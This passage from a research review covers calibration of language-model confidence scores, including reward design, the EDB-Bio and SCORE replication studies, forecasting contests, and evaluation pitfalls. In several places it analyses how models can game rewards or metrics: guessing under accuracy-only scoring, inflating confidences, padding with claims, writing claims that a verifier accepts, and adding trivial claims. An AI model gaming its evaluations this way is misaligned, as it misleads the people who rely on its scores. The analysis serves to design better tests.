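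Systems can combine these signals. If agreement among the samples gives a score of 0.8 and the model's own check of the claim gives 0.6, equal weights produce 0.7. The best weighting depends on the model. On TriviaQA, Abbasli and colleagues got the best results by giving agreement a weight of 0.3 for Mistral and 1.0 for GPT-4o.

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. Researchers set the weights using questions with known answers. A probe adds very little computation to running the model, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it offers a good balance between computation and performance. But outsiders can't use a probe on a model whose activations are secret, and it may learn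 to recognize easy topics instead of correct answers.

The probes in that work estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly if asked again, not how likely a particular answer is to be correct. If a model solves a problem seven times in ten, the ideal estimate for the question is 0.7. Giving 0.7 to every answer produces a Brier score of 0.21, because the estimate doesn't distinguish the seven correct answers from the three wrong ones. A reader who wants to judge a single answer needs a method that examines that answer.

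Scores for whole questions are better for deciding where to spend computing time. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability μ, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^k. With μ = 0.1, sixteen attempts have an 81% chance of producing a correct proof, which Lean can then identify. With μ = 0.001, the chance is under 2%. Yang and colleagues used a probe to predict whether the model Qwen3-8B would solve each of 500 mathematics problems within 64 attempts. The probe's mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.154 for predictions based on whether one attempt had succeeded.

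### Does scoring each claim help?

Abbasli and colleagues have a language model split an answer into claims of at most 15 words, score each one separately, and correct the scores using questions with known answers. One standard correction, Platt scaling, converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by one constant and adds another. This can correct scores that are too extreme or too high overall, but it preserves the ranking of the claims unless the first constant is negative, which reverses the ranking.

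Abbasli and colleagues' method had mixed results on TriviaQA. Compared with uncorrected whole-answer scores, it reduced calibration error for GPT-4o, from 0.090 to 0.006, and for Qwen2.5, but increased it for Llama, from 0.046 to 0.200, and for Mistral, from 0.044 to 0.123. These figures, from their own table, contradict their statement that the error was much lower for every model. Even for GPT-4o, the Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.208 and AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Trivia questions have short answers, so they may be a poor test of a method meant for long ones.

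In an extreme case from the same table, Platt scaling cut Llama's calibration error on TriviaQA to 0.013, but its confidence scores were no better than guessing at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.495).

The researchers also report a failure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.41. They attribute this to the model confidently stating falsehoods, but another of their results suggests the opposite. The error rate averaged about 0.2% as the system went from answering only the questions it was surest about to answering all of them. The grader must therefore have marked nearly every answer correct, so the gap of 0.41 probably means that the confidence scores were far too low. The questions could have been easy for GPT-4o, or the grading could have been too lenient.

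### Why training favors guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets four right, and scores 64, with 36 errors. A developer who selects or trains models by this score will favor guessing over abstaining.

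A penalty for errors changes this. Let a correct answer earn u₁ points, an error cost u₂ and an abstention score zero. With probability p of being right, answering earns on average u₁p − u₂(1 − p). As Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Only Say What You Know*, this is positive only when

p > u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model should abstain when its confidence is below 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 with a penalty of 3 and to 0.9 with a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model's score drops to 28, while the cautious one still scores 60. A penalty of a ninth of a point would cancel the gain from guesses that are right 10% of the time.

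The model has to estimate p, but small errors in the estimate lower its expected score only slightly. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model estimates that an answer has a 78% chance of being right when the true chance is 70%. It answers when it should have abstained, and loses 0.2 points on average. An estimate that is off by at most ε lowers the expected score by at most (u₁ + u₂)ε, because it changes the decision only when p is within ε of the threshold.

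### Rewarding the true probability

A penalty teaches a model when to answer, but an answer at 0.76 and an answer at 0.99 look the same to the reader. To get a number as well, developers can ask the model to state a probability p and give it a reward of

1 − (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. This is one minus the claim's Brier penalty, so the model earns the most on average by stating the claim's true probability, q. For a claim with q = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.75 and stating 1 earns 0.70.

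Training scores each stated confidence against whether the claim turned out true, not against q. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the claim was true, an attempt that stated 1 gets a higher reward than one that stated 0.7. Training on other claims that the model treats as similar, 30% of which turn out false, moves its stated confidence back toward 0.7. The model therefore learns how often claims of that kind were true in its training data, which may differ from how often they are true elsewhere.

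The calibration reward works less well when the model also chooses which claims to make. Liu and Wang tried adding a point to it for each true claim. The model made more true claims, but about 95% of its confidences rose above 0.9, probably because better claims raise the reward much more than better confidences do. If 84% of a model's claims are true, stating a confidence of 1 for all of them instead of 0.84 loses only 0.026 points per claim. Replacing a false claim with a true one, both stated at 1, gains 2 points.

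The combined reward may also have encouraged padding. Liu and Wang subtracted a fixed penalty for each claim. If the penalty was 0.6, as in their main experiments, a false claim with a confidence of 0 would still have added 0.4 points to the reward.

### Training confidence and accuracy separately

Liu and Wang designed their method, CURE, to avoid this conflict. Before it composes an answer, the model lists the claims it might use and gives each a confidence. Training has three stages:

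1. **Format.** The model learns from about 3,000 examples. A program called VeriScore has checked each claim in them against web searches, and a larger model has adjusted the confidences to match. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning.
2. **Confidence.** The model answers each prompt four times. The larger model takes the attempt with the worst Brier score and corrects its confidences without changing its claims. Training then teaches the small model to prefer the corrected version. Because the two versions make the same claims, the model can learn only from the difference in confidence.
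3. **Accuracy.** Each claim that passes the check earns 0.4 points and each one that fails costs 0.6. By the formula above, a claim is worth making if its chance of passing exceeds 0.6. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, which should leave the model's way of stating confidence alone.

When a user asks a question, the system drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8 and prints the confidence next to each remaining claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained with CURE. The baseline for the share of claims that passed the check is L2RF, an earlier method that rewards accurate, detailed and relevant answers but does not train confidence. For AUROC, the baseline is Llama before training, with confidence taken from token probabilities. Before training, 74.5% of Llama's claims passed the check on LongFact and 45.7% on Biography.

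| Test | Claims that passed, L2RF | Claims that passed, CURE | AUROC before training | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

On FactBench, the best version of the combined reward reached an AUROC of only 0.621, so separating the stages helped the model tell true claims from false ones. CURE's probabilities are still poor, with a Brier score of 0.195 on FactBench (lower is better). Three of the four versions with the combined reward did slightly better. If 84.4% of the scored claims were true, a system that gave every claim a probability of 0.844 would have scored 0.132.

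On Biography, training made the calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC all worse. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was seldom right and gave every claim low confidence, so its confidence happened to match its accuracy. That could account for the worse calibration error and Brier score, but not for the worse AUROC, which depends only on how the claims rank by confidence.

### What readers lose when doubtful claims disappear

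Luo and colleagues' method, calibration-aware generation, also trains a model to leave out doubtful material. VeriScore checks each step in a model's reasoning, and the researchers mark the step "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims have support. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on reliable steps and add nothing new. The model trains on about 5,000 such examples and learns to write the labels itself. Smaller models get another round of training, in which a larger model trained this way guides them token by token as they write.

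When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the model's reasoning, its answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

Luo and colleagues score answers with F1, which combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains. Their method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score over five tests from 61.5 to 71.8 out of 100. The best rival method, reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy, reached 68.1. Training the model to refuse whole questions lowered its score to 24.2, because a refusal removes supported claims along with unsupported ones.

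The final answers of the three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter. Some of the lost text was wrong, but F1 may not reflect the loss of true claims because it gives no extra credit beyond the number expected for the subject. If that number is 15, an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 0.86. Shortening it to 17 claims, 15 of them supported, raises the score to 0.94, although half of the supported claims are gone.

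Even perfect calibration does not prevent this loss. Suppose a system assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 50 claims, 0.7 to 30 and 0.4 to 20, and each number matches how often those claims are true. Then 74 of the 100 claims are true. If the system keeps only claims at 0.8 or higher, accuracy rises from 74% to 90%, but it drops 29 true claims along with 21 false ones. Liu and Wang found the same trade-off when they varied CURE's cutoff, although their model was more accurate than the original one at a given level of coverage.

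Both methods used VeriScore in training and were also evaluated with it, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to write claims that VeriScore accepts.

Dropping doubtful claims makes sense for an answer about what to pack for a trip, but it would delete the conjectures from a record of what is established and what is conjecture. "The leukemia drug helps patients", with a confidence of 0.3, would disappear along with the model's mistakes, and readers wouldn't know that the question was open. The record could keep every claim with its confidence, and each application could use its own cutoff.

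### Predicting the results of biology experiments

Claims from search results and trivia tests are a poor measure of whether a model can weigh scientific evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a test of this ability built from real experiments. Released in October 2026, it contains 96,000 training hypotheses from three fields, plus 2,000 test hypotheses for each field. The hypotheses are about whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, whether a type of cancer cell needs a certain gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant raises or lowers a trait.

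For each hypothesis, the model receives between 2 and 16 experimental results, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. It doesn't receive the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly. One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib makes a certain gene more active in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes a lung cancer line in which the drug made the gene less active and a skin cancer line in which it made the gene more active. The withheld result supported the hypothesis.

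A low probability here is a prediction that one experiment will fail to confirm the claim, not that the claim is false. In the drug experiments, about two thirds of the unsupported hypotheses had inconclusive results, and only a third had a clear effect in the opposite direction. In the other two fields, about 85% were inconclusive.

The researchers tested two leading models in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They also trained three versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B, on the hypotheses and called the result Ibis0. They trained two versions with a reward of one minus the squared error, one that reasons in writing before answering and one that answers immediately. The third is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of words, and they trained it with a different proper scoring rule. The table's last column shows the Brier score after Platt scaling.

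| Model | AUROC | Brier score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were much too low on average, and their Brier scores were worse than they would have been if the models had always answered 0.5. Platt scaling, which needs only two constants per field, removed most of the gap between the two models and the trained ones. Like training, it requires past results from the same field.

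The low probabilities may have been a reasonable response to an artificial test. Only about 9% of drug measurements show a significant effect, and cells need the gene in about 10% of the gene measurements, but the researchers chose hypotheses so that half were supported. A model that starts at 9% and sees evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 should answer 28%, but the right answer on this test would be 80% because the starting point is 50%. Claude's scores in the three fields fit this explanation. It scored 0.338 on drugs and 0.292 on genes, but 0.202 on genetic variants, where the source is a catalog of mostly significant findings. But telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

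### Overreacting to single results

Igoe and colleagues also showed the models one result at a time and compared each change in probability with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. They summarize the comparison as a slope on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size, and a slope below 1 means they were too large.

Every model overreacted. Qwen3, answering at once, had a slope of 0.13. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, but with this slope the evidence justified multiplying them by only 4^0.13, or 1.2, which would have brought the probability to 54%. The Ibis0 version that answers at once had a slope of 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. The slopes for GPT-5.6-sol and Claude were in between.

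Some of this apparent overreaction is noise. A model that writes its probability in words may give a different number each time it is asked, and this random variation lowers the slope. But the Ibis0 classifier always gives the same number for the same input, and its slope was only 0.41. It also gave more weight to results near the start of the list, although their order was random. The model with the best Brier score was therefore not the best at judging a single new result, which a system that maintains a record of claims must do each time someone publishes a paper.

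Claude made large changes to its odds in response to individual results, but over 16 results these changes mostly canceled out. On average, the odds moved toward the correct answer by a factor of only about 1.4.

### Choosing the next experiment

A confidence score can also help researchers decide what to test. If a claim is at 50%, an experiment that would move it to either 90% or 10% is more informative than one that would move it to 55% or 45%. The first experiment removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty and the second only 0.007.

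Igoe and colleagues had the Ibis0 classifier estimate this gain for each of 16 possible experiments, using another model to simulate the results, and then run the experiment with the highest estimate. The first experiment it chose provided 0.155 bits on average. When the researchers instead asked language models to choose an experiment directly, the best result was 0.062 bits, and Ibis0 did no better than the other models.

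The comparison favors the classifier because the researchers also used it to measure how much information each choice provided. The method was only slightly better than asking Claude on a more direct measure, the probability given to the correct answer.

### Calibration carries over to new fields, but discrimination doesn't

A system that tracks scientific claims will encounter subjects outside its training data. To test how well the classifier handles such subjects, Igoe and colleagues trained it on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. The last two columns show how much of the benefit of full training remained, where 0% means no improvement over the untrained model.

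| Field left out | Brier score | Calibration benefit kept | Discrimination benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

The model kept much of its improvement in calibration but had learned almost nothing that helped it rank hypotheses in a new field. In two of the three fields, it did worse than always answering 0.5. Even the calibration result may not hold elsewhere. In every field, half the hypotheses were supported, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the model could have carried over little more than the habit of giving answers that average 0.5. In a field where 10% of hypotheses succeed, the same habit would make it badly overconfident.

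The training and test data also overlap. For 53% of the test hypotheses about genetic variants, the hidden result appears as evidence for another hypothesis in the training or validation data. Removing all such cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorization explains little of their advantage in familiar fields. A laboratory using Ibis0 in another area of biology would still need completed experiments from that area to train the model to weigh the evidence and to check whether its probabilities are reliable.

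## Testing confidence scores against replications

A laboratory can check a model's probabilities against experiments the laboratory has completed. An evaluator who wants to test a system across many fields must first decide what counts as the right answer. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gives a typical example, the claim that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The evaluator could ask psychologists whether they believe it, or repeat the study with new participants. For a claim about prime numbers, a proof would establish the right answer.

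| Standard | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Whether specialists accept a claim, reject it or consider it open | Whether the specialists are right |
| Replication | Whether a finding recurs in new data | Whether the explanation for it is right, or whether a finding that fails to recur is false |
| Formal proof | Whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | Anything about experiments, or whether an unproved statement is false |

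Expert consensus is usually the easiest standard to obtain, and test sets such as ProClaim-eval rely on it. But language models are trained on much of what the experts wrote, so a model may score well only because it has learned a field's opinions. Those opinions can also be wrong, as they were about the exponent of matrix multiplication.

A replication produces evidence that was not available to the model or the experts. But it is expensive and tests only one finding. If an original study of time pressure and its replication used the same misleading questionnaire, they could agree and both be wrong.

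Formal proofs leave almost no doubt about the statements they prove, but they provide labels only for claims that someone has proved or disproved. Those claims are probably easier than open conjectures, so a system's record on them may overstate how well it judges the open ones.

### What SCORE found

The largest test of confidence scores against replications comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. It began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and tested samples of those claims in three ways.

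| Question | Papers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility: does the same analysis of the same data give the same result? | 143 | 74% did at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Robustness: do other reasonable analyses of the same data agree? | 100 | 74% of the new analyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replicability: does the finding recur in new data? | 164 | 49% did |

Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers in the reproducibility study. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of the results were at least approximately reproducible, compared with 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

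The program's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a confidence score that predicts replication well may be of little help in judging whether the original analysis was sound. A record of claims would need separate fields for the three results.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from the 164 papers. The researchers counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 151 claims (55%) replicated. The rate for papers is lower, at 49%, because it counts each paper once, however many of its claims the researchers tested. For 24 claims, the new data showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

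The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline was likely because the researchers replicated only positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to report a positive result.

Researchers first picked papers at random but could replicate only those for which they had the money, expertise and materials, so the 164 papers are not a random sample of social science. A system's score on these claims may not apply to findings that are too expensive to repeat.

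### How well people and machines predicted the results

SCORE tested two ways of collecting human forecasts. In the repliCATS project, groups discussed each claim before giving probabilities. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets that paid out according to the replication results, and researchers read the prices as probabilities.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) gives median success rates of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The Center for Open Science's announcement reported only each method's best result, 76% and 78%, and appears to have attributed each figure to the wrong method.

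Participants forecast the results for about 3,000 papers, but the researchers checked accuracy on only 37 replications. The forecasts were right for 27 of the 37 (73%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 85%. Both methods ranked a claim that replicated above one that didn't about three times in four (a median AUROC of 0.76). These rankings are useful for deciding what to replicate first, but *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

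*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three automated systems in SCORE did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Synthetic Markets had bots trade on each claim, while MACROSCORE and A+ used other kinds of machine learning. The developers designed the systems to predict experts' assessments because they had many human judgments and few replication results. The systems' scores matched the distribution of those judgments modestly well, which shows that a system can learn roughly how confident experts tend to be without learning which claims deserve that confidence.

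These systems are older than current language models, which can do some of SCORE's other work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data for 180 SCORE studies and told it to write and run its own analyses. It produced a usable estimate for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. On a subset of 82 studies that people had also reanalyzed, Claude agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the human analysts.

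The original papers may be wrong, so the higher figure does not mean that Claude was more accurate. A program that always agreed with the paper would score 100% and never find a problem. Claude was given the paper and told to test its claim, so it may have followed the paper's approach more closely than the human analysts did. Its effect size estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but at only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. *ReplicatorBench*, a test for AI agents that run replications, addresses this problem by including studies that did not replicate, according to Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*.

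### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's Predicting Replicability Challenge tested whether newer methods could do better. Teams received the results of earlier replications as training data. For each new claim, they got the paper's details and key statistics, including the p-value where available. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Teams submitted a probability that each claim would replicate. Each team could submit up to three sets of probabilities per round, and only its best set counted.

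| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

In the first round, every team's Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, but better than about 0.33, the expected score for picking probabilities at random.

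For the second round, teams could also train on the results of the first. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, a preprint, reports that the median AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The forecasts were now informative, but seemed less so than the human forecasts in SCORE, although those covered different claims.

The Center for Open Science wants Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such systems to evaluate research. When half the claims replicate, a calibrated system could reach 0.20 by assigning a replication probability of about 0.72 to half the claims and 0.28 to the rest.

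The third round used claims from a different project, on health behavior. The Center for Open Science attributes the weaker results partly to a smaller gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated claims, but more to worse calibration. It suggests that teams may have expected about 55% of claims to replicate, as in the second round, but only 46% did in the third.

This explanation accounts for only a small part of the loss. Always answering 0.55 when 46% of claims replicate gives a Brier score of

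(0.55 − 0.46)² + 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.0081 + 0.2484 = 0.2565

The best constant answer, 0.46, would have a Brier score of 0.2484, so the wrong base rate adds about 0.008. Adding 0.09 to every probability from a better, calibrated forecaster would raise its score by the same amount, 0.0081. That would move a team from 0.245 to above 0.25, but a team that scored far above 0.25 must have had other problems.

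Overconfidence about the highest-rated claims can worsen a team's score more than a wrong base rate. The claims given the highest probabilities in round three replicated much less often than predicted. If a team gave 0.9 to eight of the 41 claims and 60% of such claims replicated, its overconfidence on those eight would worsen its expected score by about 0.018, more than twice the effect of the wrong base rate.

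The classifier in EDB-Bio kept much of its calibration in a new field but lost nearly all its ability to rank claims. In the contest, the change of subject seems to have hurt the systems' calibration more than their ranking. With only 41 claims, this difference could be due to chance.

The center planned to publish a fuller analysis in autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

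### A stronger baseline than 0.5

A system that reads whole papers should have to beat a stronger baseline than a constant prediction. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, predict replication from statistics alone. They treat each study's result as a true effect plus random error and estimate how large true effects tend to be in a field. They can then use a study's p-value to calculate how often a new study of a given size would find a significant effect in the same direction.

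In their model, a same-sized replication in psychology has a 44% chance of success when the original p-value is 0.005 and a 37% chance when it is 0.01. The claim about conflicting goals and time pressure had a p-value of 0.006. If it is typical of psychology, its chance of replicating is slightly above 40%, without taking into account how plausible the idea is.

Vu and Faridani compared the model with prediction markets on 70 findings from earlier replication projects. The model's Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220. The model did better in economics, the markets in social science, and they tied in psychology, so neither is clearly better. The comparison suggests that the p-value already contains much of what expert traders know about replication. Since the contest's teams usually received p-values, the center could run this model on the same claims and report how much each AI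 system improves on it.

### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication may be weak evidence against a claim. Vu and Faridani consider a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05. They estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero, meaning so small that a study of the same size would detect it less than 5% of the time. A successful replication lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%.

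A failed replication changes confidence less than a successful one because failure is likely whether or not the effect is real. Most such findings in economics have a real effect, but it is often smaller than the original estimate, and a new study of the same size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. In experimental social science, the chance that the effect is close to zero starts much higher, at 76%, and a failed replication raises it to 82%.

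Most replications in SCORE were much more sensitive than this. Their median chance of detecting an effect as large as the original was 99.6%. But true effects may be much smaller than the published ones, and detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about six times as many participants as detecting one of 0.25.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) used simulations to test SCORE's methods for judging success and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. Combining each pair of studies statistically, with corrections for bias in the original, gave evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. Some claims that failed to replicate therefore probably describe real but smaller effects.

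Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to their papers. The share that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%, partly because the definitions do not all apply to the same papers. A system that always answers 0.49, close to the rate under their main definition, would have almost no calibration error by that definition, but an error of 0.067 by the most lenient one and 0.042 by the strictest. Both figures are several times the error from expecting 55% instead of 46%.

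Noise in the outcomes also limits the best possible score. If every claim in a test were true and each replication had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a perfect forecaster would answer 0.8 every time and score 0.16. A system that answered 1, the correct probability that each claim is true, would get a worse score of 0.20. An evaluator should therefore ask for the probability that a particular replication will succeed, and a record of claims should store that number separately from the probability that the claim is true. After one failed replication, "contested" is usually a better label than "refuted".

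### How evaluations mislead

The outcomes used to test a model may already be in its training data. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examined how well language models predict whether large cancer trials will reach completion, and found that the models recognized most of the trials and recalled many outcomes. The best model still showed some skill on outcomes dated after the models' training cutoffs, with an AUROC of about 0.72. A simpler statistical baseline got most of its apparent skill from a database field that recorded the outcome. To avoid this, evaluators have to give every system each record as it stood when the forecast was due.

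SCORE's results have been public since April 2026, so they are not a clean test of models trained after that. In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, entrants will use researchers' plans to forecast the results of forthcoming social science trials. The first round opens in December 2026, and the pilot has $500,000 in prizes.

Luck affects results more in small tests, especially when only a team's best attempt counts. A team that assigns 0.4 or 0.6 to each claim by flipping a coin has an expected score of 0.26, but on 41 claims it has a 27% chance of beating 0.25. If it submits three independent sets, the chance that at least one beats 0.25 is 60%. With three sets on 130 claims, the chance is about 33%. The success of eight out of 15 teams in the third round is therefore weak evidence of skill. The difference between the top-rated and bottom-rated claims is better evidence, although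 all 15 teams rated the same 41 claims and the figures use each team's best set.

Larger tests reduce this problem. A system that answers 0.7 or 0.3 and is on the right side of 0.5 for 65% of claims has an expected Brier score of 0.23. The test needs about 360 claims before the system's lead over always answering 0.5 is twice the standard error. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest in which professional forecasters led AI systems by 0.26 points per question. That lead is too small compared with the variation between questions to be evidence of a real difference.

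A system can also get a respectable accuracy score by giving nearly the same answer for every claim. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) tested markets of trading bots on 30 SCORE claims. According to the *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* by Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026), prices in the bot-only markets stayed between about 0.62 and 0.76, so the bots predicted that all 30 claims would replicate. The accuracy of such predictions is the share of claims that replicate. The ranking within that narrow range could still be informative, so evaluators should report AUROC as well as accuracy.

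A system that chooses its own claims can improve its score by adding easy ones. Suppose it makes ten difficult claims, gives each a confidence of 0.5 and gets five right. Its accuracy is 50% and its Brier score is 0.25. It then adds 40 trivial claims, such as "The study had participants", and gives each a confidence of 1. Accuracy rises to 90% and the Brier score falls to 0.05, although its performance on the difficult claims has not changed. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the list of claims in advance, or by having someone group the claims by difficulty and scoring each group separately.

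### How current models do on facts

Tests of factual knowledge now penalize wrong answers more than abstentions or report the two separately. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a November 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Without such a minimum, a model that refused every question would have the best rate, zero.

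A hallucination rate can be a share of all responses or only of the questions a model did not get right. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4.2%. If the rate covers all responses, the model makes about four errors and leaves 51 questions unanswered. If it covers only the 55 questions the model did not get right, the model makes about two errors and leaves 53 unanswered. In both cases, a reader can trust most of the answers but gets none to about half the questions.

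A system that records claims also needs to get easy questions right every time, because otherwise an established fact could get a different label each time someone asks. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models achieve this on easy questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, from another company, scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding because a model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row.

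*SciPredict*, a test from the company Scale, measures how well AI models predict the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The leading models tested were about as accurate as human experts but poor at identifying which of their predictions were reliable.

When a model answers "I don't know" on a test of settled facts, it means the model lacks an answer that people have. The correct response to a conjecture is that nobody knows. A model could do very well on AA-Omniscience by admitting ignorance and still be unable to tell a fact it doesn't know from a question nobody has settled.

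### A test that includes open questions

A better test would allow "open" as a correct answer. Evaluators could give each system a claim and a date and ask for the probabilities of three labels: supported, refuted and open. The systems would also estimate the probability that the claim is true, or that a planned study will confirm it, and evaluators would score this estimate once the answer was known. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would change its correct label from "open" to "supported" without changing whether it is true.

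The evaluators could build the test as follows:

1. Collect open claims from several fields. Mathematicians could supply unsolved problems, medical reviewers could supply questions with inadequate evidence, and the NUBASE and NASA databases already mark some of their entries as uncertain or controversial.
2. Match each open claim with a supported one and a refuted one that are about equally well known and similarly worded. Otherwise a system could learn that famous conjectures are open and ordinary statements are settled.
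3. Have two specialists label each claim independently after a fresh search, and record the date. If they disagree about whether the evidence is adequate, keep both labels and count each as half an answer.
4. Include claims whose status changed after the systems' training ended, and report results for them separately. Systems that can search should get only sources dated up to the day in question.
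5. Ask about each claim several times in different words, to measure how often the label changes.
6. Vary the share of open claims between batches without announcing it, so that systems cannot rely on a base rate from an earlier round.

A natural score is the sum of squared errors over the three labels, where lower is better. A system that gives each label equal probability scores (1/3 − 1)² + 2 × (1/3)², or 0.67, on every claim. If a third of the claims are open, a system that always answers "open" with certainty averages 1.33, so labeling every claim "open" does badly.

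An average over all the claims would hide whether a system can recognize open questions, which is what this test is meant to measure. Suppose a system labels every settled claim perfectly but gives every open claim a probability of 0.5 for "supported", 0.5 for "refuted" and 0 for "open". It scores 0 on the settled claims and 1.5 on the open ones. If a third of the claims are open, its average is 0.5, better than dividing the probability equally would score, even though it never recognized an open question. The evaluators should publish a separate score for each label, and report how often systems present open claims as supported and how often as refuted.

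With about 400 claims per label, the sampling error in a rate near 50% would be around five percentage points either way. The labels would contain some errors too, as Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems did. If a system classifies an "open" claim as settled and cites a proof or a trial, specialists should check the source before counting the answer as wrong. If the system is right, they should correct the label and score every system again.

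## What readers do with flags and stated confidence

A system could label every claim correctly and still leave its readers no better informed, because they may ignore or misread the labels. A flag helps if people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Making them trust the system more or less overall is not an improvement in itself.

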